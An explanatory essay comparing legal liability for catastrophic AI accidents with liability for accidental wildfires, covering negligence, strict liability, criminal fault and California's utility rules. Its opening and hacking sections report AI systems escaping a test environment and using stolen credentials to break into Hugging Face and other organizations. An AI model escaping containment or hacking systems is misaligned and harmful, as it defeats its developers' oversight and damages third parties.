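# Strict liability for catastrophic accidents caused by AI, compared with liability for accidental wildfires

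## Negligence, strict liability and criminal fault

When an AI system causes a disaster that nobody intended, the law must decide who is responsible and whether it matters that they were careful. This became a practical question in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Anthropic later reported that its own models had hacked three other organizations. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawsuits over such break-ins are possible, but that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden.

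The dispute is about frontier developers' liability for catastrophic harm. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models; statutes usually identify such companies by the computing power or money used in training. Catastrophic harm is mass death or injury, or damage of about a billion dollars or more, though each bill sets its own threshold. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ elementary computing operations. Under the bill, harm is catastrophic if, in one event or over twelve months, it kills 100 people, seriously injures 500, does $1 billion of damage to property or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure.

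A common argument is that because prosecutors charge people who start wildfires by accident, they should also charge AI companies whose systems do harm by accident. In Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk*, the economist Dean Baker instead compares AI executives to drunk drivers and wants them to face heavy bills and possibly jail. Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* makes the comparison with hacking, arguing that a human who did what OpenAI's models did would face investigation and perhaps prosecution.

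All of these confuse whom the state should punish with who should pay for the damage. An accidental fire can raise the second question without the first. In 2013 a fire burned 43 square miles near Palm Springs, California, and cost an estimated $15 million to put out. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a California homeowner be sued for a wildfire?*, officials blamed a warped electrical box belonging to a man named Tarek Al-Shawaf, and the federal government wanted him to pay. Such a bill would ruin most people, but it carries no prison term. Prosecutors do charge some people over accidental fires, though they generally need to show recklessness or criminal negligence. Civil liability for fires without any fault applies mainly to California's electric utilities.

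The word "liable" can refer to several different rules. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* lists Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, the White House adviser David Sacks and the former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan among those who endorse liability for AI companies, and the three could easily have different rules in mind. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* illustrated the difference with a dog that bites someone. The commenter thought the owner should pay for the stitches, but called it "frankly deranged" to treat the owner as though he had deliberately bitten the victim himself.

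A claim for the cost of treating an injury, such as stitches, is a tort claim. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that tort covers nearly everything for which one private party can sue another, apart from breach of contract. The injured person brings the case and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Compensatory damages cover the loss, and a court may add punitive damages to punish or deter. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the sentence can be prison or a fine that does not go to the victim. The same event can lead to both a tort claim and a prosecution. Regulators can also fine a company for ignoring a safety rule before anyone is harmed.

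### Negligence and the Hand test

Most accident claims in the United States rest on negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. A hypothetical case from *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) shows what each element involves. Researchers at an AI company test a new model's capabilities by prompting it to write a computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment measures and damages property on millions of machines.

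Duty is easy to establish here, because everyone owes reasonable care to people whose bodies or property their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. The duty is much narrower for purely financial or emotional injury. According to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, existing negligence law gives a customer no claim against a developer whose carelessness leads its AI sales agent to defraud that customer.

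Breach means that the company failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by running the test behind a barrier it had not checked. Courts consult precedent and expert opinion to decide this, and they treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. To prove causation, the owner of a ruined machine must show that it would have kept working if the company had taken that care, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable. The last element is damage, so if a worm escaped but harmed nothing, nobody would have a negligence claim, however careless the laboratory had been.

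How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a barge. In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke loose in a harbour while a tug was trying to move it, drifted off and sank; the man who should have been watching it had gone ashore. Judge Learned Hand had to say when an owner is at fault for leaving a barge unattended. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), he made the owner's duty depend on the probability that the barge would break away, the gravity of the injury if it did, and the burden of adequate precautions. He then put this into algebra. Call the probability P, the loss L and the burden B. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

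B < P × L.

The right-hand side is the expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so it makes sense to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it removes.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model whose expected harm is $200 million, for example a one in a hundred chance of a $20 billion disaster. Spending $10 million on further testing and better safeguards would cut the expected harm by $120 million, to $80 million. Because this reduction far exceeds the cost of the precautions, a developer that skips them is negligent. The total expected cost to society, including the precautions, is $90 million if the developer takes them and $200 million if it doesn't.

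The test requires only precautions that cost less than the expected harm they prevent. If spending another $30 million would lower the expected harm only from $80 million to $60 million, the developer can skip that step and still count as careful. Economists like the rule because, in theory, it leads a rational company to spend on safety until another dollar would reduce expected harm by less than a dollar.

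Trials apply the Hand test less precisely, because nobody can state the probability of an AI catastrophe with confidence and juries grasp a particular missing safeguard more easily than a ratio. Weil argues in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that AI developers are currently liable only when they omit well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the injury. If so, a safeguard that nobody in the industry has adopted yet could easily be justified under the Hand test and still never come up in court.

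### Strict liability

Even when the developer takes due care, $80 million of expected harm remains. Under negligence, the victims bear that loss because the developer has not breached its duty, whereas strict liability shifts it to the developer. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between these rules as a core dispute over harm done by AI agents. *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) notes that a plaintiff must still prove causation and damage to recover under strict liability.

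The modern rule for dangerous activities grew out of an English case, Rylands v Fletcher, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Water from a mill owner's new reservoir had burst through old mine workings underneath and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had collected on his land something likely to cause harm if it escaped.

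American judges now look mostly to the Restatements, treatises that summarize the law without binding any court. Section 520 of the Second Restatement, from 1977, tells them to weigh six factors in deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous (or "ultrahazardous", an older word for the same thing):

1. whether it carries a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. how likely it is that the resulting harm will be great;
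3. whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is outside common usage;
5. how unsuitable it is to the place where it goes on;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The sixth factor is a little odd. Strict liability is supposed to spare the court from asking whether the defendant's conduct was justified, but this factor requires the court to ask part of that question about the activity as a whole.

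Section 20 of the Third Restatement, from 2010, cuts the list to two conditions and requires both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everybody involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Blasting qualifies. It is needed for tunnels and mines, but Porcaro (2026) points out in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that some risk remains of debris landing where nobody expected. Driving also stays dangerous when drivers are careful, but it fails the second condition because nearly everyone drives. Common usage was one of six considerations in 1977, but under the Third Restatement it rules out strict liability altogether, as Ramakrishnan stresses. This change matters for any technology that spreads quickly. Scholars disagree about whether frontier AI development meets either test.

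Wild animals are another standard example, and people often compare AI to a tiger. They use the comparison to argue for different rules, often without noticing. Jack Nelson, security chief and deputy general counsel at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker that a tiger's owner who puts no lock on the cage is responsible for the missing lock. That is a negligence argument, because it faults the owner for omitting a precaution. Under strict liability, the owner pays even if the cage was well locked. *Product liability*, an editorial in the newspaper DT Next, uses the tiger to illustrate strict liability, arguing that training and careful guarding make no difference once the animal has bitten a neighbour.

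Product liability, the liability of makers and sellers for defective products, is only partly strict, despite its reputation. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) traces how the strict rule took hold in cases about manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its design, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. The maker is liable however careful it was. When the plaintiff challenges the design itself, most courts ask whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which is close to the Hand test. The Third Restatement's 1998 volume on products goes further and requires the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have kept the benefits and reduced the danger, but few courts have adopted that requirement. Claims about missing warnings also depend on reasonableness.

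A dangerous AI model will usually be more like a product with a design defect than one with a manufacturing defect, since every customer gets the same model and it is the one the developer meant to ship. Courts have not settled whether AI is a product, but even if they decide it is, victims would in most cases still have to argue about something very like reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's bill would avoid this by making developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of any defect.

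### The ladder of fault

Lawyers grade fault by how far a person's conduct fell short of reasonable care and by the person's state of mind. A camper's handling of a fire can involve any level of fault.

| Fault | What the camper does | Civil damages | Criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Drowns the fire and stirs the ashes, but a root smoulders underground and flares up days later | Only under strict liability | Generally none |
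| Negligence | Leaves after a quick look, without checking the embers | Yes | Rarely |
| Criminal negligence | Walks away from open flames in dry grass and high wind, giving the danger no thought | Yes | For some offences |
| Recklessness | Knows about the grass and the wind, and leaves the fire burning anyway | Yes | For many offences |
| Intent | Sets the grass alight on purpose | Yes | Yes |

Criminal negligence is a gross departure from reasonable care, worse than the ordinary lapse that is enough for a civil suit. Recklessness also requires that the person consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. An AI developer may therefore be reckless if it releases a model after its own staff have warned of a serious danger. A developer that never checked for the danger may be guilty of criminal negligence at most.

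Civil liability can therefore apply at every level of fault, and negligence is its usual starting point. Criminal law generally requires more fault. Mondaq's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that it generally requires a wrongful act and a guilty state of mind, and that it mostly does not punish merely inadvertent conduct. Some offences, however, need no proof of fault. Lawyers call this strict criminal liability, which is easy to confuse with civil strict liability. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should …* distinguishes the two chiefly by the penalty, which in criminal cases can include jail.

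The comparison with hacking is weakest on the defendant's mental state. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally or knowingly enter a protected computer without authorization. A person who broke into Hugging Face's servers would easily meet that standard. But OpenAI says its models got in by circumventing its controls, and Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that the guilty mind must belong to a human. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence that somebody at the company meant the break-in to happen or knew it was happening. For an accidental fire, recklessness or criminal negligence may be enough to convict.

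## When people who start wildfires by accident are charged or sued

In California, the usual charge for starting a wildfire by accident is unlawfully causing a fire. The offence, set out in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 452*, covers anyone who recklessly burns a building, forest land or other property. The maximum sentence depends on what the fire does.

| Result of the fire | Grade of offence | Longest prison term |
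|---|---|---|
| Someone suffers great bodily injury | Felony | 6 years |
| An inhabited building or property burns | Felony | 4 years |
| Another structure or forest land burns | Felony | 3 years |
| Other property burns | Misdemeanor | None, though jail is possible |

For the three felonies, a judge can impose county jail or a fine instead of prison.

The required mental state is the same in every row. Under Public.Law's *Penal Code section 450*, the defendant must have known that the act might start a fire, and ignoring that risk must be a gross departure from how a reasonable person would behave. Someone who missed the danger only because they had chosen to get drunk also counts as reckless. Since the sentence depends on the result, two people who take the same risk can face very different penalties if the wind is stronger for one of them.

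If a fire kills somebody, prosecutors can add a charge of involuntary manslaughter, which requires only criminal negligence. Someone who never thought about the danger can therefore be convicted of a felony if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct created a high risk of death or serious injury.

Arson is a separate crime that requires malice, but a person can act maliciously without meaning to start a wildfire. The California Supreme Court decided such a case in *In re V.V.* (2011). In 2008 two 17-year-olds climbed a hill in Pasadena, where one lit a large firecracker and the other threw it. It landed in dry brush and started a fire that burned five acres. The juvenile court accepted that they had tried to avoid setting the hill alight, but still found that they had committed arson. The Supreme Court agreed, holding that a deliberate act can be malicious if a reasonable person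 who knew the same facts would have realized that the hillside would very probably burn, even if the boys didn't realize it. In that respect arson requires less than section 452, under which the defendant must actually be aware of the risk. Most accidental fires still fall outside the arson law, because acts like lighting a campfire in a ring of stones are not highly likely to cause a wildfire.

Prosecutors do not always have to show even criminal negligence. Section 13000 of the state's Health and Safety Code, which appears in the Bakersfield Municipal Code's *Health and Safety Code*, makes it a misdemeanor to let a fire escape without taking every reasonable and proper precaution, a standard close to ordinary negligence.

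Other rules punish risky conduct before it does any damage. During a burn ban, a camper who lights a fire breaks the law even if they put it out safely. California also regulates the distance between power lines and nearby plants. After the 2018 Camp Fire, the public broadcaster KQED reported that a district attorney was considering charges for breaches of these clearance rules, as well as for reckless arson and manslaughter. Breaches of rules like these are easier to prove, since the prosecutor usually needs to show only that the defendant broke the rule.

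### The El Dorado Fire

On 5 September 2020, Refugio and Angelina Jimenez went to a park in Yucaipa, in Southern California, for a party to reveal the sex of their baby. They set off a smoke bomb for a photograph, and it ignited dry grass. *Gender reveal party sparked fatal California wildfire, couple admits* (Velie, 2024) reports that they tried to put out the flames and called 911, but heavy winds spread the fire. It burned more than 22,000 acres. *Two Sentenced in Yucaipa, CA, LODD Fire Sparked at Gender-Reveal Party* (Uranga, 2024) describes the day as scorching and reports that the fire destroyed five homes and injured two firefighters and 13 other people. It also killed Charles Morton, the leader of a specialist firefighting crew, when flames overran the remote area where firefighters were cutting fire breaks.

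Prosecutors charged the couple with 30 crimes in July 2021 (Meeks and Silverman, 2021, *A couple whose 2020 gender reveal party allegedly sparked a deadly wildfire*). The charges were one count of involuntary manslaughter, seven felony counts of recklessly causing a fire and 22 misdemeanors. The charges together carried up to 20 years in prison.

The sentences were far lighter. Insurance Journal's *Father in Gender-Reveal That Sparked Fatal 2020 California Wildfire Pleads Guilty* (2024) reports that Refugio Jimenez pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter and to two counts of recklessly causing a fire to an inhabited structure. He received a year in jail, two years of probation and 200 hours of community service. Angelina Jimenez pleaded guilty to three misdemeanors and received a year of probation and 400 hours of community service. The court ordered the couple to pay victims $1,789,972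 in restitution.

Because they pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether they had been aware of the risk. The evidence of recklessness was presumably that they had lit a pyrotechnic device near dry grass in extreme heat. Calling 911 afterward could not make that less reckless, because recklessness depends on what they knew when they lit the device.

A larger fire can lead to a less serious conviction. In Arizona in 2017, Border Patrol agent Dennis Dickey shot a package of coloured explosive at his gender-reveal party and started a fire that burned 45,000 acres. Laursen (2018), in *How a Baby Gender Reveal Party Sparked an $8 Million Arizona Wildfire*, reports that he pleaded guilty to one misdemeanor and agreed to pay $100,000 and a further sum. His fire killed nobody, which is probably much of the reason his conviction was less serious.

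The federal government also sued the companies behind the Jimenezes' smoke bomb, seeking $41 million for firefighting and damage to federal land. Prosecutors said the companies knew about the danger but failed to design and label the device safely or warn customers properly, according to East Idaho News' *A gender reveal mishap sparked a deadly wildfire*. A judge allowed claims for negligence, breach of the Health and Safety Code and "trespass by fire", Courthouse News reported. She refused triple damages for the burnt trees because California reserves those for intentional harm. The case never reached a verdict. Three companies agreed in June 2026 to pay a little over $4 million, about a tenth of what the government had sought, according to Bloomberg Law's *Companies to Pay US $4 Million Over Deadly California Wildfire* (2026).

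### A campfire that was not a crime

John Budish's fire burned many more homes than the Jimenezes' did, but the case against him failed before trial. In 1980 two landowners hired him to clear brush and keep trespassers off their property in a canyon in Los Angeles County. He and his girlfriend lived there in a trailer. Its stove had no fuel, and the owners never kept their promise to fix that, so the couple heated water on a campfire in a small stone ring. The owners had warned him about lighting fires, although they once accepted coffee he had made over a campfire. A county sign beside a nearby road prohibited fires in the area.

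One November morning Budish made coffee over a fire and, by his account, put the fire out with sand. The air was calm until shortly after eight o'clock, when the wind picked up. It eventually exceeded 50 miles per hour and repeatedly knocked over a portable outhouse. By mid-morning the brush was burning. The wildfire damaged or destroyed more than 80 homes and burned over 6,000 acres of national forest.

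Prosecutors charged Budish under section 452, and a judge dismissed the charges. On appeal, Compton (1982), in *People v. Budish*, accepted that the evidence was enough to show the campfire had caused the disaster, though defence experts thought a careless smoker was a more likely cause. There was no evidence that Budish had been aware of the risk of a widespread fire and consciously disregarded it. He had used the fire ring for many days without trouble and apparently with due care.

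The prosecutors lost even though they did not yet have to meet the high standard of proof for a criminal trial. At that stage they needed only a rational basis for thinking Budish guilty, and the court had to draw every legitimate inference in their favour. The sign and the owners' warnings showed that somebody thought fires there were dangerous, but the court wanted evidence of what Budish himself understood about the danger.

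### PG&E's guilty plea

A company's state of mind is harder to establish. On 8 November 2018, the Camp Fire started beneath a transmission tower belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large California electric utility. According to the Butte County District Attorney's *The Camp Fire Public Report* (2020), the fire reached the town of Paradise, seven miles away, in less than an hour and a half. It destroyed about 18,800 structures and killed 84 people. Many accounts give 85 deaths, but Power Magazine's *PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Involuntary Manslaughter Counts in 2018 Fire* explains that a grand jury found that one was a suicide.

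In June 2020 PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, pleaded guilty in a county court on the company's behalf to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one count of unlawfully causing a fire. KQED reported that the judge read out each victim's name.

The fire began when a metal hook holding up a high-voltage line broke. The hook was at least 97 years old and had worn through as it swung in the wind. Equipment sometimes fails without anyone being at fault, so the prosecution depended on what PG&E knew. Long (2020), in *Comments of The Utility Reform Network on the Request for Safety Certification*, reproduced the district attorney's findings for a consumer group that wanted regulators to deny PG&E a safety certificate. They describe warnings going back three decades:

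- In 1987 PG&E's own laboratory examined similarly worn hooks from another part of the same original line.
- By 2006 its risk analysts knew that failing equipment caused fires, and they listed ageing infrastructure as a gap in its precautions.
- In 2010 a consultant recommended climbing the towers to inspect them every three to five years. PG&E essentially ignored the advice; one of its directors later said that the consultant's data were unreliable.
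- In 2012 five structures on the line collapsed, and PG&E still didn't look more closely at it.

Over the years PG&E inspected its old lines less often, less thoroughly and with less expert staff. The district attorney compared this to buying a used car without a test drive and driving it until it fell apart. He concluded that PG&E had known about the risk and ignored it, which made it reckless under section 452. For the manslaughter counts he had to show conduct so far from ordinary care that it amounted to disregard for human life. He found no evidence, however, that PG&E was reckless or criminally negligent in leaving lines of this voltage out of its new programme for cutting power in high winds.

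KQED reported that PG&E was fined $3.48 million, the maximum, and would also pay $500,000 for the investigation and up to $15 million to supply local people with water. The basic fines were $10,000 for each death and $50,000 for the fire, a total of $890,000. The rest of the $3.48 million was probably the surcharges that California adds to criminal fines. PG&E could not go to prison, and it said it would refuse probation. It was already on federal probation over a 2010 gas explosion that killed eight people. The victims' compensation came from a settlement in PG&E's bankruptcy, because the district attorney expected the bankruptcy to reduce or cancel any restitution the criminal court ordered.

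No executive faced charges. Under civil law, an employer often has to pay for what its employees do in the course of their work. Under California's criminal law, however, a company officer is guilty only if he or she took part in the wrongdoing, or knew of it and had control over it. According to the findings in Long, the wear had probably been visible for at least 50 years. Scores of employees should have been able to see it, but none recorded it. One division looked after the towers and another the power lines, and each assumed that the hooks were the other's job. Committees made many of the decisions, some of them in the 1980s and 1990s. The district attorney thought it almost impossible to prove that someone who made a maintenance decision in 1995 had knowingly created the risk of a catastrophe more than twenty years later. He could attribute all this knowledge to the company but not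 to any one person in it. The case for prosecuting AI companies faces the same difficulty.

### Who pays for an escaping fire

English law was once much harsher on people whose fires spread. In Beaulieu v Finglam (1401), a court held that a householder was liable for a fire that spread from his house to his neighbour's, however careful he had been, and even if a servant or guest had started it. He escaped liability only if a stranger was to blame.

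Parliament gradually dropped this rule. An act of 1774 protected people from liability for fires that began accidentally on their property, and in 1847 an English court held that this protection did not cover fires started through negligence. From then on, liability for ordinary fires depended largely on fault. American courts also generally required the victim to prove carelessness.

When a careless person started a fire that spread from building to building, courts still had to decide how much of the damage that person should pay for. In Ryan v New York Central Railroad (1866), the railroad had carelessly set fire to its own woodshed in Syracuse, and the flames spread to Ryan's house about 130 feet away. New York's highest court refused to make the railroad pay for the house. The judges thought it natural for the shed to burn, but said the fire's spread depended on the wind, the weather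 and how the nearby buildings were made, none of which the railroad controlled. They also worried that in a crowded city one careless moment could create a debt larger than any private fortune, because an owner could insure his own house but not the whole neighbourhood.

The insurance argument has some force, but the rule was strange because the further a fire spread, the smaller the share of the damage the person who carelessly started it had to pay for. Most American courts outside New York refused to follow the rule.

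California has no such cut-off for people who start fires. Section 13007, added in 1953 and reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 13007*, makes anyone who sets a fire or lets one escape wilfully, negligently or in violation of law liable for the damage to other people's property. Section 13008, as printed by Justia, applies to anyone who lets a fire on their land escape without exercising due diligence to control it. People with burns or other injuries can bring an ordinary negligence claim.

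Under California's *Health and Safety Code section 13009* (Public.Law), public agencies can separately recover firefighting costs from a person who starts a fire, or lets one escape, negligently or in violation of law. They can also recover them from a property owner who was officially told to remove a fire hazard and failed to do so in time. Until 1971 the fire had to reach someone else's property, but the legislature removed that requirement, according to the California Attorney General.

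These costs can be large. PCCC (2020), a brief from a company fighting such a claim, put the state's spending on the Sherpa fire at more than $12 million. The state blamed the fire on a man who it said worked for the company. Plaintiff Magazine's *New developments in California wildfire law* explains that the California Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that an employer can have to pay for a fire its employee starts negligently or unlawfully, even if the employer was not careless. Federal agencies make similar claims. *Southern California Edison Agrees to Pay United States $82.5 Million*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California, describes the utility's settlement over the 2020 Bobcat Fire as the district's largest ever for federal wildfire costs.

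California waives firefighting costs for some prescribed burns, which clear away vegetation before it can feed a bigger fire. The state wants these burns done and relies partly on private people to carry them out. Under *Civil Code section 3333.8* (Public.Law), a person whose burn escapes owes nothing for fighting it if the burn met certain conditions, including that a certified expert had approved a written plan.

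A careful person whose fire escapes usually owes nothing. If a careful camper's legal fire flares up days later and burns down a neighbour's house, the camper doesn't have to pay the neighbour or the fire service. The neighbour has to claim on their own insurance or bear the loss, and taxpayers cover the cost of the firefighting. If there had been a burn ban, the camper could have to pay for both the house and the firefighting, because lighting the fire would have been illegal. If a carefully maintained power line had burned the house down instead, the utility would generally have to pay for the house.

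## California's electric utilities pay for wildfires without proof of fault

The rule that makes a careful utility pay for a burned house comes from Article I, Section 19 of California's constitution, which deals with governments taking land. The state can go to court to take a strip of someone's farm for a road, a process called condemnation, but it must pay the owner just compensation. The section also requires payment when the government damages private property for public use. If the government does the damage without going to court first, for instance when a new public drain floods a house, the owner can sue for compensation. Lawyers call this inverse condemnation, because the owner starts the case instead of the government.

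*Enhancing California's Resiliency to Natural Catastrophes* (2026), a California Earthquake Authority study ordered by the state legislature, describes the doctrine as a way of spreading losses. If a city drain serves 100,000 households and does $500,000 of damage to one house, the homeowner could be ruined, but the households could cover the loss by paying $5 each. That argument applies even if the city built the drain carefully, so the homeowner doesn't have to prove negligence.

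### How the rule reached private companies

California's three largest electric utilities, PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas and Electric, belong to private shareholders. In Barham v Southern California Edison (1999), a state appeals court applied the clause to Edison despite its private ownership, after a fire started on one of the company's power lines. The court saw no significant difference between private and public utilities in how they supply electricity.

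Edison tried again in Pacific Bell v Southern California Edison (2012), a case about damaged telephone equipment. It argued that it couldn't spread a loss as a city could, because it needed permission from the state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), to raise its prices. The court rejected the argument because Edison had no evidence that the CPUC would refuse.

In City of Oroville v Superior Court (2019), the California Supreme Court made clear that the doctrine has limits. Dentists sued the city after sewage backed up into their office, but they had never installed a valve that the plumbing rules required to keep sewage out, and the city won. According to the CPUC's *Senate Bill 254 Information and Recommendations* (2026), a property owner must now show that the facility carries an inherent risk because of the way it was deliberately designed, built or maintained,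 and that this risk was a substantial cause of the damage.

A power line that throws sparks when the wind blows a branch against it should meet this test, because the danger is inherent in running wires overhead through vegetation. The utility cannot defend itself by showing that it had good reasons to run the line overhead, such as the millions of dollars a mile it would have cost to bury it. It might have a better defence if a driver crashed into a pole and brought the wire down.

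The rule covers only property, because the constitution mentions only property. Suppose a well-maintained line starts a fire that destroys a family's house and badly burns the mother. The utility must pay for the house, but the family must prove negligence or some other wrong to recover anything for her injuries. Relatives of people who die in the fire must also prove a wrong to recover for those deaths.

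### The regulator's refusal in San Diego

In 2007 the Witch Fire and two other fires burned large parts of San Diego County, and San Diego Gas and Electric paid to settle the claims against it. It then asked the CPUC to let it recover $379 million of the cost from its customers. In 2017 the CPUC refused because it found that the company had not managed its system prudently, so the shareholders had to bear that cost.

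The court in Pacific Bell had seen no reason to expect this refusal. Courts had made utilities liable without fault on the theory that customers would share the loss, but the regulator then decided whether customers would share it based on whether the company was at fault.

The regulator had a good reason to ask, because if customers covered every loss, the company's owners would lose nothing when it was careless. Most customers also cannot switch to another power company. But the San Diego decision came ten years after the fires. A utility had to pay victims first and might not find out for years whether it would get any of the money back, which made lending to utilities riskier.

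### PG&E's bankruptcy

PG&E faced the same uncertainty over much larger sums. It filed for bankruptcy in January 2019, two months after the Camp Fire, for which it later pleaded guilty to manslaughter. AP's *Newsom returns to a defining California fight* (2026) puts PG&E's potential liability at tens of billions of dollars. The bankruptcy halted the victims' lawsuits, and the victims had to negotiate alongside the company's other creditors.

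In the settlement, a trust for fire victims received $13.5 billion, about half of it in PG&E shares, so the amount victims got depended partly on PG&E's share price. Insurers, and investors who had bought claims from them, received $11 billion in cash. The trust has not been able to pay its approved claims in full. The California Legislature (2026) was considering a bill that would order the CPUC to assess such shortfalls and recommend ways for utilities to cover them without charging customers.

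Strict liability gave these victims a strong claim, but a company can pay only what it has. Bankruptcy also hurt customers, because it raises a utility's borrowing costs, and the utility recovers much of that increase through electricity bills.

### The wildfire fund

In July 2019 California passed AB 1054, a law that created a $21 billion fund to pay claims for future fires. Shareholders of the three big utilities contributed half. Their customers are contributing the other half through a charge on their bills until 2035, about $2.50 a month for the average customer. The fund spreads a utility's losses across about 11 million households, more than three-quarters of those in the state, whereas previously a utility could spread them only among its own customers.

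When a utility's equipment starts a fire, its own insurance covers roughly the first $1 billion of claims in a year, and the fund covers claims above that. The CPUC then reviews the utility's conduct. Shareholders have to repay what the fund spent only if that conduct was unreasonable, and the repayment is generally capped at 20% of their investment in the utility's power lines.

A utility's conduct is reasonable if a reasonable utility would have done the same in good faith in similar circumstances. To get a safety certificate from the state, a utility needs an approved plan for preventing wildfires, a safety committee on its board and executive pay that rewards safety. If it had a certificate when the fire started, the CPUC must presume that it behaved reasonably unless somebody raises a serious doubt. All three companies have held certificates continuously since July 2019, so the starting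 assumption after any fire is that customers will pay.

The outcome depends on fault in some respects and not in others:

| Utility's conduct | Does it owe victims for property? | Does it owe victims for deaths and injuries? | Who bears the cost in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | Generally not | Mainly customers, with the shareholders' contribution to the fund |
| Unreasonable | Yes | Yes, if victims prove negligence | Shareholders up to the cap, then the fund |

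California's rule is strict only between the utility and the owner of the damaged property. Whether shareholders or customers ultimately pay for the damage depends on a CPUC review much like a negligence inquiry. If a utility's managers expect to pass that review, strict liability gives the utility little more financial reason to prevent a fire than negligence would, apart from the effect on its insurance and borrowing costs.

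### The Eaton Fire

The fund was supposed to last 10 to 15 years, long enough for the utilities to make their lines safer. In January 2025, less than six years after the fund began, the Eaton Fire destroyed much of Altadena, near Los Angeles, and killed 19 people. CalMatters' *Newsom makes last-minute push to help California utilities facing wildfire bills* (2026) reports that state and county investigators concluded in August 2026 that Southern California Edison was responsible. They traced the fire to one of the company's transmission towers.

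In late 2025, without waiting for that finding, Edison began offering compensation to victims, which allowed it to draw on the fund. Early estimates of insured losses from the fire exceeded $15 billion, and total losses were well above that. The California Wildfire Fund (2025) had already acknowledged that the claims could exhaust the fund. Legal Planet's *California wonders if it is doing wildfire risk all wrong* (2025) cites an estimate of $95 billion to $164 billion for all property and capital losses in Los Angeles County, but that includes losses from the Palisades Fire, which has not led to claims on the fund.

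In September 2025 the state passed another law, SB 254, which allows the fund's administrator to raise up to $18 billion more. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, customers and shareholders would pay $9 billion each, and customers would start paying in 2036, when the existing charge on their bills would otherwise have ended. The new money can pay only for fires that start on or after 19 September 2025, so none of it can go to victims of the Eaton Fire.

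Even this may not be enough. The Earthquake Authority, which runs the fund, calculated that a fund would need $36 billion to have a 75% chance of lasting 20 years. If customers paid for all of it, the average customer would pay an extra $8.50 a month. The fund would still have a 10% chance of needing more money within 11 years. These figures come from thousands of simulated sequences of fires and depend heavily on the assumed frequency of very large fires.

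### The attempt to change the rule in 2026

SB 254 also ordered a study of alternatives. In its January 2026 recommendations to the Earthquake Authority, the CPUC argued that strict liability had turned utilities and their customers into "wildfire insurers with no policy limit". Between 2019 and 2024, the CPUC authorized the three companies to collect about $40 billion from customers for wildfire prevention and liability. At the end of 2024, the average PG&E household paid $212 a month for electricity, including $31 for wildfire prevention and $10 for liability.

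The CPUC also argued that utilities should not have to pay as though they alone caused the damage. Climate change has dried out vegetation, fuel has built up in forests, and people have built more homes in places that burn. The judges in Ryan v New York Central Railroad reasoned similarly. But the CPUC still wanted victims to be compensated, by a wider group possibly including local governments, insurers and the state.

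The Earthquake Authority followed in April with a list of options. One was to abolish inverse condemnation for fires caused by utilities, so that victims and insurers would have to prove fault. This would probably require voters to amend the state constitution. The Authority conceded that the change might save less than it seems, because many victims already sue for negligence as well. Under California law, a negligent utility can still be liable for all of the victims' economic losses, even if other people's mistakes made the fire worse.

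Another option was to stop insurers from recovering their payments from utilities. If a homeowner's insurer pays $700,000 to rebuild a house, it can currently claim that amount from the utility that caused the fire, a right called subrogation. According to the Authority, abolishing this right would cut total settlement costs by roughly 35 to 40%.

This would shift the cost of fires to insurers, who would try to raise premiums, but it would not make fires less destructive. The Authority saw some advantages in the shift, because premiums vary with a home's fire risk and so give owners a reason to make their homes safer, and because charging for fires through electricity bills is particularly hard on poorer households. But insurers had already withdrawn from many of the riskiest areas, and might withdraw further if they could not raise premiums enough. The estimate of 35 to 40% therefore measures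 how much utilities would save, and is of little use in judging whether Californians as a whole would be better off.

The Authority also suggested ending punitive damages against utilities, capping damages for emotional distress, and setting up an office to pay victims quickly. Claims against utilities take four years on average to resolve, and legal costs take 25 to 40% of what survivors receive. These delays and costs weaken the common argument that strict liability simplifies cases because nobody has to prove fault. Many victims still try to prove fault so they can recover for more than property damage.

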